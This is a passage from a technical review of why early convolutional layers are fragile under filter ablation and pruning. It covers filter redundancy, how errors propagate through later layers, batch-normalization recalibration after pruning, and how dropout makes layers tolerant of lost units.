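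To test whether the ReLU causes the pairing, Shang and colleagues replaced it with a version that passes on both max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0) from every filter. When they did this in the first four layers of an ImageNet network, the opposite pairs disappeared from those layers. In a VGG-style network, they made the change only in the first layer and halved the number of filters there. The average error fell from 6.90% to 6.45% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.27% to 28.43% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories. So the network didn't need half of the filters when the rest passed on both signs. In an ordinary ReLU network, however, the two filters in a pair are poor substitutes for each other.

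### Overlap in orientation, scale and colour

A filter whose stripes have a similar orientation or spacing (spatial frequency) will partly respond to a lost filter's pattern. The more densely the layer's filters cover the range of orientations, spacings and colours, the better this substitute will be.

Comparisons between layers suggest that early filters overlap less than later ones. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the similarity between filters increases with depth in a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet. *RePr* (2018) found more overlap in the second layer of a small network than in the first, although both layers had some filters whose activity was almost perfectly correlated. In the same network, removing a single second-layer filter usually lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Removing a single first-layer filter usually lowered it by about 1%, but for a few filters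 the drop was more than 4%.

*Shannon observables* (2025) measured redundancy, meaning several units carrying the same information, in a convolutional autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Redundancy rose quickly during the first pass through the training data in every layer except the first, then stayed mostly constant. This shows that the first layer develops differently, but not that it ends up with the least redundancy. The result also may not apply to classifiers, which can discard detail that an autoencoder has to preserve.

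How well one filter can replace another may depend on the images. *Object recognition in primates* (2024) describes a classifier that uses the outputs of a fixed bank of filters modelled on the visual cortex, with four spatial frequencies. The researchers removed one or more frequencies and refitted the classifier each time. The two lowest frequencies were enough for effective classification when objects had a fixed size and orientation on a grey background, but they became less useful as the images varied more.

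### Colour filters and edge filters

The pruning experiments by Abbasi-Asl and Yu come closest to comparing the loss of colour filters with the loss of edge filters. Of the first 20 filters their procedure removed from AlexNet's first layer, 17 were colour filters. If about half of the 96 filters are colour filters, as the division between the two processors in the original AlexNet suggests, a random choice of 20 would include about ten. Losing a single colour filter therefore usually seems to do less damage than losing a single edge filter.

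Abbasi-Asl and Yu conclude that shape matters more than colour for recognizing objects. Alternatively, the colour filters may resemble each other more, so that the remaining ones make up for those removed. Pruning still harmed some categories, most of which have distinctive colours, such as the European fire salamander, the lorikeet (a brightly coloured parrot) and the spiny lobster.

The network still needs colour filters as a group. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) took a network trained on colour photographs and tested it on greyscale versions of the pictures. Its top-1 error, the share of images for which its single best guess is wrong, rose from 27.5% to 51.1%. Removing colour from the input affects every layer and makes the pictures unlike those the network trained on, so the increase doesn't measure what the colour filters alone contribute. A direct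 comparison would delete equal numbers of randomly chosen colour and edge filters, which neither study did.

The same pruning experiments show that much of the first layer can be removed with little loss of accuracy if one chooses the filters carefully. Abbasi-Asl and Yu removed 29 of the 96 filters without retraining, and AlexNet's top-1 accuracy fell only from 57% to 54%. When Cheney and colleagues removed the same number at random, the network lost over 70% of its top-5 accuracy. Both groups used AlexNets from the same public collection. After Abbasi-Asl and Yu removed half the filters, top-1 accuracy was still 52%. The best alternative method, which ranked filters by the size of their weights, gave an accuracy 26 percentage points lower.

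This suggests that not every first-layer filter is irreplaceable. The network needs a core group of them but can lose many others. Random deletion soon removes filters from that core, whereas the greedy search avoids them. The search tested 3,480 versions of the network to choose which half to remove, so its result is a poor guide to the effects of accidental damage. In a ResNet-50, the same procedure removed half of the first layer's filters, and accuracy fell from 75% to 72%.

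### Duplicate and inactive filters

Some first-layer filters are near-copies of others. *In situ TensorView* (2018) found a group of three similar filters and a group of two among the 16 in the first layer of a small digit classifier. It also shows how to remove a duplicate safely. If two filters have activities a₁ and a₂ and connect to a unit in the next layer through weights w₁ and w₂, they contribute w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ to its input. When a₁ and a₂ are nearly equal, this is close to (w₁ + w₂)a₁, so one can delete the second filter and add its outgoing weight to that of the first.

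Ordinary ablation deletes filters without adjusting the next layer to compensate, so the next layer's input changes even though almost no information is lost. A layer can therefore contain many near-copies of the same filters and still be fragile under ordinary ablation.

Some first-layer filters do nothing. In the ResNet-50 studied in *DeepTracker*, two of the 64 first-layer filters never changed during training, probably because a high initial learning rate had pushed them into a state where their ReLUs always output zero. Setting their weights to zero had no effect on performance. Zeroing other, randomly chosen first-layer filters added a few thousand errors on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Some of those errors may come from batch normalization, which generally turns a zeroed filter into a constant signal.

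*CRAFT* (2023) reports that a large fraction of the first-layer filters in a widely used face-recognition network are inactive. Deleting an inactive filter does no damage, so these filters lower the average damage from random deletion. But they cannot substitute for a working filter, and they leave the layer with fewer working filters than its width suggests.

Removing weights can also disconnect filters that were working. *Input-Layer Starvation* studied a network whose 64 first-layer filters have only three weights each. Deleting the smallest 80% of the weights in every layer left 46% of these filters with no input weights. In tests with narrower and wider first layers, the share of filters still connected predicted the damage better than the number of surviving weights. AlexNet's filters have 363 weights each, so scattered deletion is very unlikely to disconnect one.

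### Replacing or thinning the first layer

A network doesn't need any particular set of first-layer filters if its later layers can adapt to the ones it has. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two halves and trained an AlexNet-like network on each. They then copied the first layer from one network, froze it, and trained new later layers on the other half of the categories. The resulting network was about as accurate as one trained entirely on those categories.

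The filters can also be constrained or fixed in advance with little loss of accuracy. *GaborNet* (2019) forced AlexNet's first-layer filters to follow the formula for a Gabor filter, learning only the formula's parameters. By the end of training on ImageNet, its accuracy was almost identical to that of an ordinary AlexNet. In a much smaller network, *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) replaced the six first-layer filters with fixed Gabor filters oriented at 30-degree intervals. Accuracy fell by 0.62 percentage points from 99.09%.

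The choice of filters can still matter. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) built networks from sets of 16 small kernels and tested them on photographs of flowers. Accuracy was about 74% with fixed random kernels and about 80% with kernels that started as edge filters and were then trained. Training the random kernels raised accuracy by less than a point, so it did not make up for the poor starting point.

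Networks can also learn to work with far fewer first-layer filters. In *A Low Effort Approach to Structured CNN Design Using PCA*, Garg, Panda and Roy (2018) used principal component analysis, which finds uncorrelated combinations of the filters' outputs and ranks them by how much variance they explain. They counted the combinations needed to explain 99.9% of the variance in each convolutional layer, then trained a network from scratch with only that many filters per layer.

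| Network and data | First-layer filters | Filters in the new first layer | Original accuracy | Accuracy of the new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 11 | 94.07% | 93.76% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 11 | 72.09% | 71.59% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 44 | 42.77% | 41.74% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 64 | 6 | 74.24% | 74.00% |

Some of this redundancy is unavoidable in VGG networks. Each first-layer filter covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, so it has only 27 inputs. Before the ReLU, at least 37 of the 64 outputs must therefore be linear combinations of the others, apart from a constant. The 96 first-layer filters in the AlexNet of Krizhevsky and colleagues have 363 inputs each, so their outputs need not be redundant in this way. Garg and colleagues measured the outputs before the ReLU, where two opposite filters count as one, so their method overstates how many filters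 a trained network could lose immediately.

In another experiment, Garg and colleagues removed the 32 first-layer filters of a three-layer network one at a time, retraining after each removal. One or more of the surviving filters often took on the pattern of the one removed. Sometimes this was the most similar filter, but in many cases several filters, none of them very similar to the removed one, shared its pattern between them. Substitutes can therefore develop during retraining even if the network had none beforehand.

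Retraining made less difference for AlexNet on ImageNet. By selecting filters carefully, Abbasi-Asl and Yu could remove 29 of the 96 first-layer filters without retraining and keep top-1 accuracy at 54%. Retraining let them remove only nine more at the same accuracy.

### Where the number of filters fails as an explanation

A layer with few filters is not always fragile. The first two layers of VGG-16 each have 64 filters, yet the second tolerated noise and pruning unusually well. *Lazy Evaluation of Convolutional Filters* (2016) reports a gentler test on a VGG network, which set the weakest activations in one layer to zero for each image. The most sensitive layer was the fourth, which has 128 filters.

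Cheney and colleagues' second suggestion, about redundant inputs, better fits the tolerant second layer of VGG-16. This layer takes as input 64 maps, all computed from the same small patches of 27 numbers, so many of its inputs probably overlap, although the ReLU makes them less interchangeable. The first layer has the same number of filters but takes pixels directly as input. None of these studies tested this explanation, and it does not explain why the fourth layer, which also takes feature maps as input, is so sensitive.

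## How first-layer damage spreads to the later layers

Another explanation for the first layer's fragility is that damage there passes through every later layer. In AlexNet, an error in the first layer's output goes through seven more layers before the answer, while an error in the fifth layer's output goes through only three. Training fitted those layers to the outputs of intact earlier layers, so after an ablation they receive inputs unlike any they processed in training. *How Sparsity Allocation Shapes Label-Free Post-Pruning Recoverability* (2026) describes how later layers in heavily pruned networks receive signals outside the range that the intact network produced, which contributes to the collapse of the pruned network's predictions.

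### How a small change passes through the layers

Suppose damage changes the first layer's output by a small amount δ₁, which is a list with one number for every position in every feature map. The resulting change in the output of AlexNet's eighth and last layer is approximately

δ₈ ≈ J₈ J₇ J₆ J₅ J₄ J₃ J₂ δ₁

Each J is the Jacobian of one layer, a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each input. Each entry is the change in one output per unit change in one input, for a particular image. In a ReLU layer, the entry is the weight connecting that input to that output if the output unit is active, and zero if it is inactive. A change that starts in the fifth layer passes through only J₆, J₇ and J₈.

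Each layer's Jacobian can enlarge or shrink an error. If every layer enlarged errors by 20%, a first-layer error would grow to 1.2⁷ ≈ 3.6 times its original size after passing through seven more layers, and a fifth-layer error would grow to 1.2³ ≈ 1.7 times after three. If every layer shrank errors by 20%, they would reach the output at 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21 and 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 times their original size. Early errors would then do less harm than late errors of the same size, so the explanation works only if the later layers enlarge errors overall.

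The error's size relative to the signal matters more than its absolute size. In a ReLU network without biases, the Jacobians that carry the error forward also map the first layer's whole output exactly to the last layer's output. The relative error therefore grows only if these matrices stretch the error more than the signal.

The formula holds only for small changes. Deleting half the filters in a layer switches many later ReLUs on or off, which changes the Jacobians themselves.

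### Growth with the number of remaining layers

Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, studied how much a network stretches a curve. They took a curve of inputs, such as an arc from one image to another, computed each layer's output for the points along it, and measured the length of the new curve. For dense ReLU networks with random weights, they proved that the expected length after d layers is at least of the order of

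(σ √(k / (k + 1)))ᵈ × the length of the input curve

Here k is the width of the layers, and the weights are drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ²/k. Width hardly affects the result, but depth appears as an exponent, so the length grows exponentially if each layer multiplies it by more than 1.

"Of the order of" omits a constant from each layer's factor. This constant is about one half in the proof, so the theorem guarantees growth only if σ is above about 2. A typical starting value is σ² = 2, or σ ≈ 1.4. Raghu and colleagues started a convolutional network at this value, and before training the length of the curve did not grow exponentially with depth. After training, the scale of the weights was larger in every layer, and the length grew exponentially with depth except at the pooling layers and the final dense layer.

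The proof tracks the difference between two neighbouring points from one layer to the next, and the same argument applies to a change that starts in any layer. Raghu and colleagues conclude that a change grows exponentially with the number of layers after it, so errors in early weights should reduce accuracy the most. They tested this on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 by adding noise to the weights of one layer at a time. Noise of magnitude 0.25 lowered accuracy by 70 percentage points when added to the first layer, but by only about 2 points when added to the fifth.

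The two layers also differ in ways other than the number of layers after them, such as size. In another experiment, Raghu and colleagues avoided size differences by using dense networks for handwritten digits with 100 units in every hidden layer. They gave all the layers random weights, then trained just one and left the rest frozen. Training an earlier layer gave higher accuracy, although every layer they compared had the same number of weights. This shows that earlier layers have more influence on the output, but the experiment measures how much training a layer can improve a network rather than how much damaging that layer harms it.

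*Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026) provides more direct evidence about damage. In small trained networks with 20 units in each hidden layer, noise in the first hidden layer lowered accuracy more than noise in the last. Since the layers were the same width, the difference cannot be due to the first layer having fewer units.

### Errors that fade

Errors can also shrink as they spread. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) added random noise to the input of one layer of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, making the noise 10% as large as the input. The resulting error shrank rapidly relative to the signal as it passed through the later layers.

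They attribute this to the directions that a trained layer stretches. Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and its matrix stretches one direction by a factor of 3 and shrinks the other 99 by half. A signal along the stretched direction triples. Random noise spreads evenly over all 100 directions, so its size changes by a factor of √((3² + 99 × 0.5²)/100) ≈ 0.58. Noise that started at 10% of the signal is then about 2% of it.

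This is consistent with the growth that Raghu and colleagues measured in curves between real images. A classifier has to enlarge some differences between images to tell them apart, but random noise lies mostly in directions that the network shrinks.

Ablation errors are probably more harmful than random noise. Deleting a filter subtracts its output, which is part of the signal, so later layers may pass on the error as strongly as the signal itself. Noise in a filter's weights also produces an error that depends on the image, because the network applies the same altered filter everywhere. This could explain why noise in first-layer weights did so much harm to one network while noise in another network's activity faded, but neither study tested this explanation.

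The rate of growth also depends on the architecture. Raghu and colleagues found that pooling and batch normalization both shortened the curves in their networks. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) compared 20-layer and 32-layer networks with and without skip connections, and found that the connections made all but two layers in each network more resistant to noise.

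### Harm levels off in the middle of AlexNet

Cheney and colleagues suggest that spreading errors may explain part of the difference between early and late layers, but argue that they cannot explain all of it. If spreading were the only cause, the harm should depend only on the number of layers after the damaged one. But deleting the same share of weights from AlexNet's third, fourth or fifth convolutional layer does similar harm, even though these layers have five, four and three layers after them, respectively.

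Deleting half the weights from any of these three layers lowers accuracy only slightly, so accuracy might be too coarse a measure to show differences in the underlying error. The results for whole filters make this unlikely. Deleting half the filters in any layer from the second to the fifth removes roughly half the accuracy, which leaves plenty of room for differences to appear.

A better reply is that layers can enlarge errors by different factors. If AlexNet's fourth and fifth layers left the relative error unchanged, damage to the third layer would do about as much harm as damage to the fifth. The first layer could still be more fragile if the second and third layers enlarged errors. So the levelling-off rules out a fixed rate of growth per layer, but not the general formula with Jacobians. However, Cheney and colleagues did not measure the size of the error at each layer, and without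 that, one could choose growth rates to fit almost any pattern of damage.

Depth alone does not easily explain the results for VGG-16. Its second layer has 14 layers after it, yet it tolerated noise better than several later layers. Other properties of a layer can therefore outweigh any effect of spreading errors.

### Starving the first layer of an intrusion detector

The closest thing to a controlled experiment on first-layer damage comes from computer security. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Md Anas Biswas studied a small convolutional network that sorts records of network traffic into 34 classes, one for harmless traffic and 33 for types of attack. Each record is a list of 39 numbers, and the network slides its filters along this list instead of across an image.

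The first layer has 64 filters with three weights each, or 192 in total. The second convolutional layer has 24,576 weights, and the output layer has 4,352. Biswas trained five copies of the network from different random starting points, deleted the smallest 80% of the weights in every layer, and retrained them for eight passes through the data with the deleted weights held at zero.

The main measure was macro-F1. For each class, the F1 score combines precision P, the share of the network's guesses of that class that are correct, with recall R, the share of the class's records that it finds:

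F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Pruning every layer by 80% cut macro-F1 from 0.542 to 0.271, with the five networks ranging from 0.009 to 0.405. Accuracy fell less, from 0.708 to 0.552, because some common classes were barely affected. When Biswas left the first layer's 192 weights in place and pruned the other layers as before, macro-F1 fell by only 0.013. The network kept only 154 more weights this way, 5,977 instead of 5,823.

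The number of surviving weights therefore doesn't explain the collapse. A multilayer perceptron, a network with only dense layers, lost just 0.022 with 3,007 weights left. Pruning the convolutional network with a single size threshold for all layers also avoided the collapse. This removed the same total number of weights but kept 71% of those in the first layer, and the network lost 0.014.

Biswas then varied the number of weights left in the first layer while keeping the later layers 80% pruned. He did the same with the perceptron, whose input layer normally has 9,984 weights.

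| First-layer weights left | Loss in macro-F1, convolutional network | Loss in macro-F1, perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| 1,997 | – | 0.008 |
| 998 | – | 0.006 |
| 192 | 0.013 | 0.058 |
| 154 | 0.014 | – |
| 96 | 0.055 | 0.178 |
| 38 | 0.271 | 0.323 |
| 19 | 0.468 | – |
| 10 | 0.526 | – |

The damage rises steeply once fewer than about 100 first-layer weights remain. A perceptron that had tolerated heavy pruning also failed when its input layer lost almost all its weights, so the collapse does not depend on convolution.

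A comparison of three widths gives a less simple picture:

| First-layer filters | Weights left after 80% pruning | Loss in macro-F1 | Loss with 38 weights left | Filters still connected with 38 weights left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19 | 0.436 | 0.047 | 87% |
| 64 | 38 | 0.271 | 0.271 | 54% |
| 128 | 77 | 0.191 | 0.318 | 29% |

At the same percentage of pruning, a wider first layer loses less, but when each layer has 38 weights left, the widest loses the most. These results contradict Biswas's prediction that damage would begin at the same number of surviving weights whatever the width. The share of filters that still have at least one input weight explains the last two columns better, but it does not explain the losses at 80% pruning, which leaves about half the filters connected at every width. The number of connected filters may also matter there.

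To separate the effect of removing filters from that of removing weights, Biswas also chose by hand which weights to keep. The loss was 0.212 when 96 weights were concentrated in 32 complete filters, but 0.018 when the same number were spread over all 64 filters. Spreading has a limit because a filter with only one weight left can only copy and rescale its input. With 38 weights, keeping one in each of 38 filters was no better than ordinary pruning.

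### Information that the damaged network misreads

Damage to the first layer can lower performance by removing information that the task needs, or by changing the form of that information so that the later layers process it incorrectly. If a repair restores performance without changing the first layer's surviving weights, the first layer must still have been passing on the information.

Biswas first tested for information about the collapsed classes just before the output layer of the pruned and retrained network. For each of these classes, he trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to pick out its records from the activity there. He measured each probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen record from the class higher than one from outside it. Every AUC was above 0.908, and on average the AUCs were only 0.007 lower than for the unpruned network.

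Fitting a new output layer, with everything before it frozen, raised macro-F1 from 0.271 to 0.526. Pruning had removed 80% of the old layer's weights, while the new layer had all of its weights, so some of the gain might come from the extra weights. But starving the first layer of a network that kept its full output layer throughout still lowered the score by 0.226. Most of the improvement must therefore come from refitting the output layer to the activity it receives.

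A second repair shows that the errors began with the stored means and variances used in batch normalization. Biswas recomputed these from unlabelled training data without changing any weights, and macro-F1 rose to 0.502, recovering 85% of the loss. The worst of the five networks went from 0.009 to 0.519. The share of harmless records that the networks labelled as attacks fell from 56.3% to 33.3%, close to the original 28.6%.

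Recomputing the averages in only the first normalization layer, which directly follows the starved filters, gave 98% of this improvement, compared with 1% for the second normalization layer. The errors were in the means rather than the variances, and only in a few channels, the one-dimensional equivalent of feature maps. The stored mean was off by about 0.001 standard deviations for a typical connected filter and by 0.77 for the worst.

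An error of 0.77 standard deviations in a stored mean shifts the channel's normalized activity by 0.77 at every position of every record, before the layer applies its learned scale. The later layers then process this constant shift as if it came from the input. When Biswas gradually moved the stored averages towards their correct values, performance improved almost in proportion. So a moderate error in a few early channels was enough to ruin the output of a network with only two more layers of weights.

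It is less clear why the stored means were wrong. During retraining, each layer normalizes with the current batch's means, so the weights can adapt even if the stored means are wrong. Biswas suggests that the stored means become noisy when a few channels carry most of the signal for rare classes, but he did not track them during retraining.

### Limits of the intrusion study

These repairs worked only after retraining. When Biswas recomputed the averages immediately after pruning, macro-F1 stayed near zero, going from 0.008 to 0.006. Ablation studies usually measure a network before any retraining. The finding that information survived comes from a network that had eight passes through the data to adapt to its damaged first layer, so it does not show how much information was available immediately after the damage. The later layers had also lost 80% of their weights, which means the near-zero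 score does not measure first-layer damage alone.

Recalibrating the stored averages also helped less in other cases. It recovered 65% of the perceptron's loss with 192 input weights left, but only 44% with 38 left. On TON_IoT, a smaller set of traffic records with ten classes, the convolutional network lost 0.256 under uniform pruning, and recalibration recovered 38% of that. Keeping the first layer intact reduced the loss to 0.065, so the first layer was again the main source of damage.

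The network is also very different from AlexNet. It takes tables of traffic statistics as input rather than images, and its three-weight filters are far easier to disconnect from the input than AlexNet's. Biswas does not extend the explanation to large image networks, whose first layers have thousands of weights.

The study also does not separate spreading errors from a shortage of filters, because deleting most of the first layer's weights causes both. With only two layers of weights after the first, the network is too shallow to show whether harm grows with depth. The study's strongest evidence on this question is that deleting 80% of the weights in the later layers lowered performance by 0.013, and deleting 80% of the first layer's weights as well lowered it by another 0.258.

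### Repairing pruned image networks

Pruned image networks also have misread signals, and recalibration works in them without retraining. Saikumar and Varghese trace the problem to a loss of variance that builds up from layer to layer, which they call signal collapse. If pruning multiplies the variance of each layer's output by a factor η, the final variance is the original variance times the product of these factors. With η = 0.9 in each of 25 layers, 0.9²⁵ ≈ 7% of the variance is left. The last layers then produce nearly the same output for every image. After losing 90% of its weights, a ResNet-20 assigned more than 99.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images to a single category.

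Their repair method, REFLOW, passes 50 batches of 128 training images through the pruned network and replaces the stored means and variances with those computed from these batches. The table shows its effect on two networks pruned by deleting the smallest weights.

| Network and data | Weights deleted | Accuracy after pruning | After recalibration | Accuracy before pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
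| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 54.01% | 78.50% | 91.57% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 11.79% | 49.16% | 91.57% |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | 70% | 6.78% | 61.54% | 71.96% |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | 80% | 0.11% | 43.37% | 71.96% |

In MobileNet, recalibration recovered about 84% of the lost accuracy when 70% of the weights were missing, but only 60% when 80% were missing. The remaining loss could be due to lost information, or to later layers processing their inputs incorrectly in ways that new averages cannot correct.

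Saikumar and Varghese also recalibrated MobileNet one layer at a time. When they started from the input, they saw little improvement until they reached the deeper layers, but when they started from the output, they saw large gains almost immediately. This fits the idea that errors accumulate through the network, so that the late layers receive the most distorted inputs. But Saikumar and Varghese had pruned the whole network, so the result does not show that those errors began in the first layer.

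Damage to a single layer would not build up in the same way, because the later layers would receive a weaker signal but have no missing weights to weaken it further. In a ReLU network without biases, shrinking every first-layer output by the same factor would shrink every later output by that factor too, leaving the ranking of the categories unchanged. The ranking can change in real networks because they have biases, and because deleting filters removes some signals completely while leaving others at full strength.

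This unevenness limits what a repair can do. Zhan and colleagues found that pruning leaves some feature maps in a layer almost constant and others nearly intact. They rescaled the maps in a ResNet-50 that had lost 90% of its weights, then recomputed the stored averages. Using one scaling factor for each whole layer gave 41.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and using a separate factor for each map gave 55.6%. The basic factor for a map is

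√(variance before pruning / variance after pruning)

When a map has almost no variance left, this factor is very large and would mostly amplify noise. Their method therefore moves the factor towards 1 for weak maps, which leaves the nearly dead ones almost unchanged. Recalibration can only correct the scale of signals that survive, so it can't restore those that have disappeared.

Similar repairs work in image transformers. *STARFISH* (2026) used 1,000 unlabelled images to repair a small one, DeiT-T, after pruning removed half of the units in the targeted parts. The repair raised accuracy from 7.57% to 58.75%, compared with 72.01% before pruning.

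All these image studies pruned many layers at once, so they show that later layers can process a damaged signal incorrectly, but not how much this contributes to the first layer's fragility. One could estimate the contribution by deleting random first-layer filters from AlexNet and then refitting only the later layers. The share of the lost accuracy that refitting restored would be a lower limit on the share lost to incorrect processing. For comparison, one would have to repeat the test with damage to the third or fifth layer, since refitting might help just as much there.

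## How dropout teaches a layer to survive lost units, and where that explanation stops

AlexNet's most robust layers are its two dense layers of 4,096 units, the only layers that Krizhevsky and colleagues trained with dropout. Cheney and colleagues found this robustness unsurprising, because dropout had already trained the network to work without randomly chosen units. If they are right, part of the contrast between early and late layers comes from the training method rather than from what each layer computes.

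### Training with missing units

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* to reduce overfitting, in which a network performs much better on its training examples than on new ones. For each training example, dropout removes a new random selection of hidden units, each with probability p, and training adjusts the weights of the thinned network that remains. A network with n hidden units has 2ⁿ possible thinned versions, so training reaches only a tiny fraction of them, but they all share the same weights.

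After training, all the units are active, so the original method multiplies each unit's outgoing weights by 1 − p to keep the next layer's expected input the same as during training. In the earlier example, ten units have an average activity of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.3. If p = 0.5, about five units are active during training, and the expected input is 5 × 2 × 0.3 = 3. After training, all ten are active but their weights are halved, so the expected input is still 10 × 2 × 0.15 = 3.

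Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, describe an equivalent method that divides the outputs of the active units by 1 − p during training and leaves the weights unchanged afterwards. They also tested the correction on handwritten digits, where they had to average about 50 randomly thinned networks to match the accuracy of the single scaled network.

Because of this scaling, ablating units after training differs from dropping them during training. If we delete five of the ten units from the finished network, the next layer's input is 5 × 2 × 0.15 = 1.5, half of what it usually received in training when five units were missing. Dropout trains a network to handle missing units, but not the weaker total input that an uncorrected ablation also causes.

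### The co-adaptation argument

Ordinary training adjusts each weight to reduce the error, given what the other units are doing at the time. A unit can therefore end up correcting the mistakes of a few particular units and be of little use without them. Hinton and colleagues call this co-adaptation. With dropout, those units are often missing during training, so a unit has to be useful alongside many random selections of the others.

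Srivastava and colleagues compare this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs fifty. If each person has a 50% chance of turning up, all five people in a small plot turn up with probability 1/32, and the chance that at least one of the ten plots has everyone it needs is 27%. The chance that all fifty people turn up for the large plot is less than one in a quadrillion.

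Srivastava and colleagues trained two autoencoders on handwritten digits, one with dropout and one without, each with a single hidden layer of 256 units. The two reconstructed new images about equally well. Without dropout, most units did not seem to detect anything meaningful on their own. With dropout at p = 0.5, they seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots. The researchers judged this by eye and did not ablate the units, so the experiment is better evidence for how dropout changes features than for any claim about robustness.

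Dropout also lowered the units' average activity from about 2.0 to about 0.7, and far more of the individual values were close to zero. This could make a layer more tolerant of ablation for a simpler reason, since setting a unit to zero changes nothing when its output is already zero.

### The penalty on large contributions

For a simple network we can work out exactly what dropout rewards. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the activities aᵢ of the units in one layer,

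ŷ = Σ wᵢaᵢ

and the loss is the squared difference between the output and a target t. With dropout, the output during training is

y = Σ wᵢaᵢmᵢ / (1 − p)

where mᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Each factor mᵢ / (1 − p) has a mean of 1, so y equals ŷ on average. Its variance is p(1 − p) / (1 − p)² = p / (1 − p). Because the units drop out independently, the variances of their contributions add up, and the expected loss is

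E[(t − y)²] = (t − ŷ)² + (p / (1 − p)) Σ (wᵢaᵢ)²

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second penalizes the square of each unit's contribution to the output. Srivastava and colleagues derive this penalty for linear regression and write the factor as (1 − p)/p because their p is the probability of keeping a unit.

Suppose the output depends on one feature with activity 1 and a total weight of 1, and the target is 1. If a single unit carries the feature and p = 0.5, the output during training is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so the squared error is always 1. If k identical units each carry the feature with weight 1/k, the penalty (the expected squared error) is k × (1/k)² = 1/k.

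| Identical units | Weight of each | Penalty at p = 0.5 | Chance that all drop out together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6.25% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1% |

Dropout therefore favors copies, but each additional copy helps less. A second copy reduces the penalty by 0.5, and an eleventh by only 0.009. Each copy also takes up a unit, so a narrow layer with no units to spare has to give up some features to copy others.

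The formula rewards any arrangement in which many units each contribute a little to the output, even if they respond to different things. Srivastava and colleagues expected units in the same layer to keep learning different things. They considered copying a poor defence against lost units, for the same reason that repeating a message is an inefficient way to protect it against a noisy channel.

The derivation also holds only for a linear output and squared loss. Srivastava and colleagues note that deep networks have no comparably simple formula, so the penalty is only a guide to what dropout encourages in AlexNet.

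### Equally important units in a linear network

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, extended the analysis to a network with one hidden layer and no ReLUs. For hidden unit i, let vᵢ be the list of its incoming weights and uᵢ the list of its outgoing weights. Training with dropout then minimizes

ordinary loss + (p / (1 − p)) Σ ‖uᵢ‖² ‖vᵢ‖²

where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of weights. This is the same penalty as before, averaged over all inputs and added up over all outputs. The product ‖uᵢ‖ ‖vᵢ‖ measures how much influence unit i has on the output.

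They proved that at the lowest value of this loss, every hidden unit has the same influence. This is because a sum of squares is smallest, for a given total, when its terms are equal. Two units with influences of 3 and 1 give 3² + 1² = 10, while two units with influences of 2 each give 2² + 2² = 8. In a linear network, replacing the hidden units with suitable mixtures of them can always even out the influences without changing the output, so a network with uneven influences never has the lowest loss.

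For a linear autoencoder that uses the same weights in both layers, they proved the stronger result that the influences are equal at every local minimum, however small the dropout rate. They also trained linear networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and 20 or 80 hidden units, using dropout rates of about 9%, 33% and 50%. The variance of the influences fell towards zero in every case, and it fell faster at higher dropout rates.

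A layer whose units have equal influence differs from the one Meyes and colleagues found in their digit classifier, where some units mattered far more than others. But equal influence does not make the units dispensable. If a layer has 20 equally influential units that all do different things, removing ten still removes half of what the layer contributes.

A second result is more relevant to losing many units. The minimum penalty for computing a given function is inversely proportional to the number of hidden units, as in the example with copies. Dropout also favours functions that pass fewer independent signals through the hidden layer, since it shrinks all the signals and removes the weakest. If a layer of 80 units ends up carrying only 20 independent signals, at least 60 of its units are linear combinations of the others and therefore redundant.

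These theorems assume that the correct output is an exact linear function of the input, that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the loss is averaged over all possible inputs rather than a finite training set. The proof also depends on mixing hidden units without changing the output, which ReLUs generally prevent. AlexNet meets none of these conditions, so we can't use the theorems to infer how uniform its dense units are.

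### Ablation up to and beyond the training rate

Morcos and colleagues doubted that dropout would protect a network however many units were ablated. They reasoned that a network needs only enough copies of each feature to withstand the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that rate, ablation should start to remove all the copies of some features.

As more units are removed, the share of features that lose every copy could rise quickly. If every feature has four copies, removing a random 30% of the units eliminates all four copies of about 0.8% of the features. Removing 50% eliminates about 6% of the features, and removing 80% eliminates about 41%.

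To test the idea, Morcos and colleagues trained dense networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks learned the true labels, and others learned randomly assigned labels, which a network can only memorize. They then removed more and more units and measured accuracy on the training images, since accuracy on new images is meaningless when the labels are random.

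All the networks lost little accuracy until the share of missing units reached the dropout rate used in training. Past that point, the networks that had memorized random labels lost accuracy much faster than those that had learned the true labels. Because both kinds were trained with dropout, the difference must come from what they learned. A network that memorizes probably uses more of its capacity, so it can lose fewer units without misclassifying some of the images it memorized.

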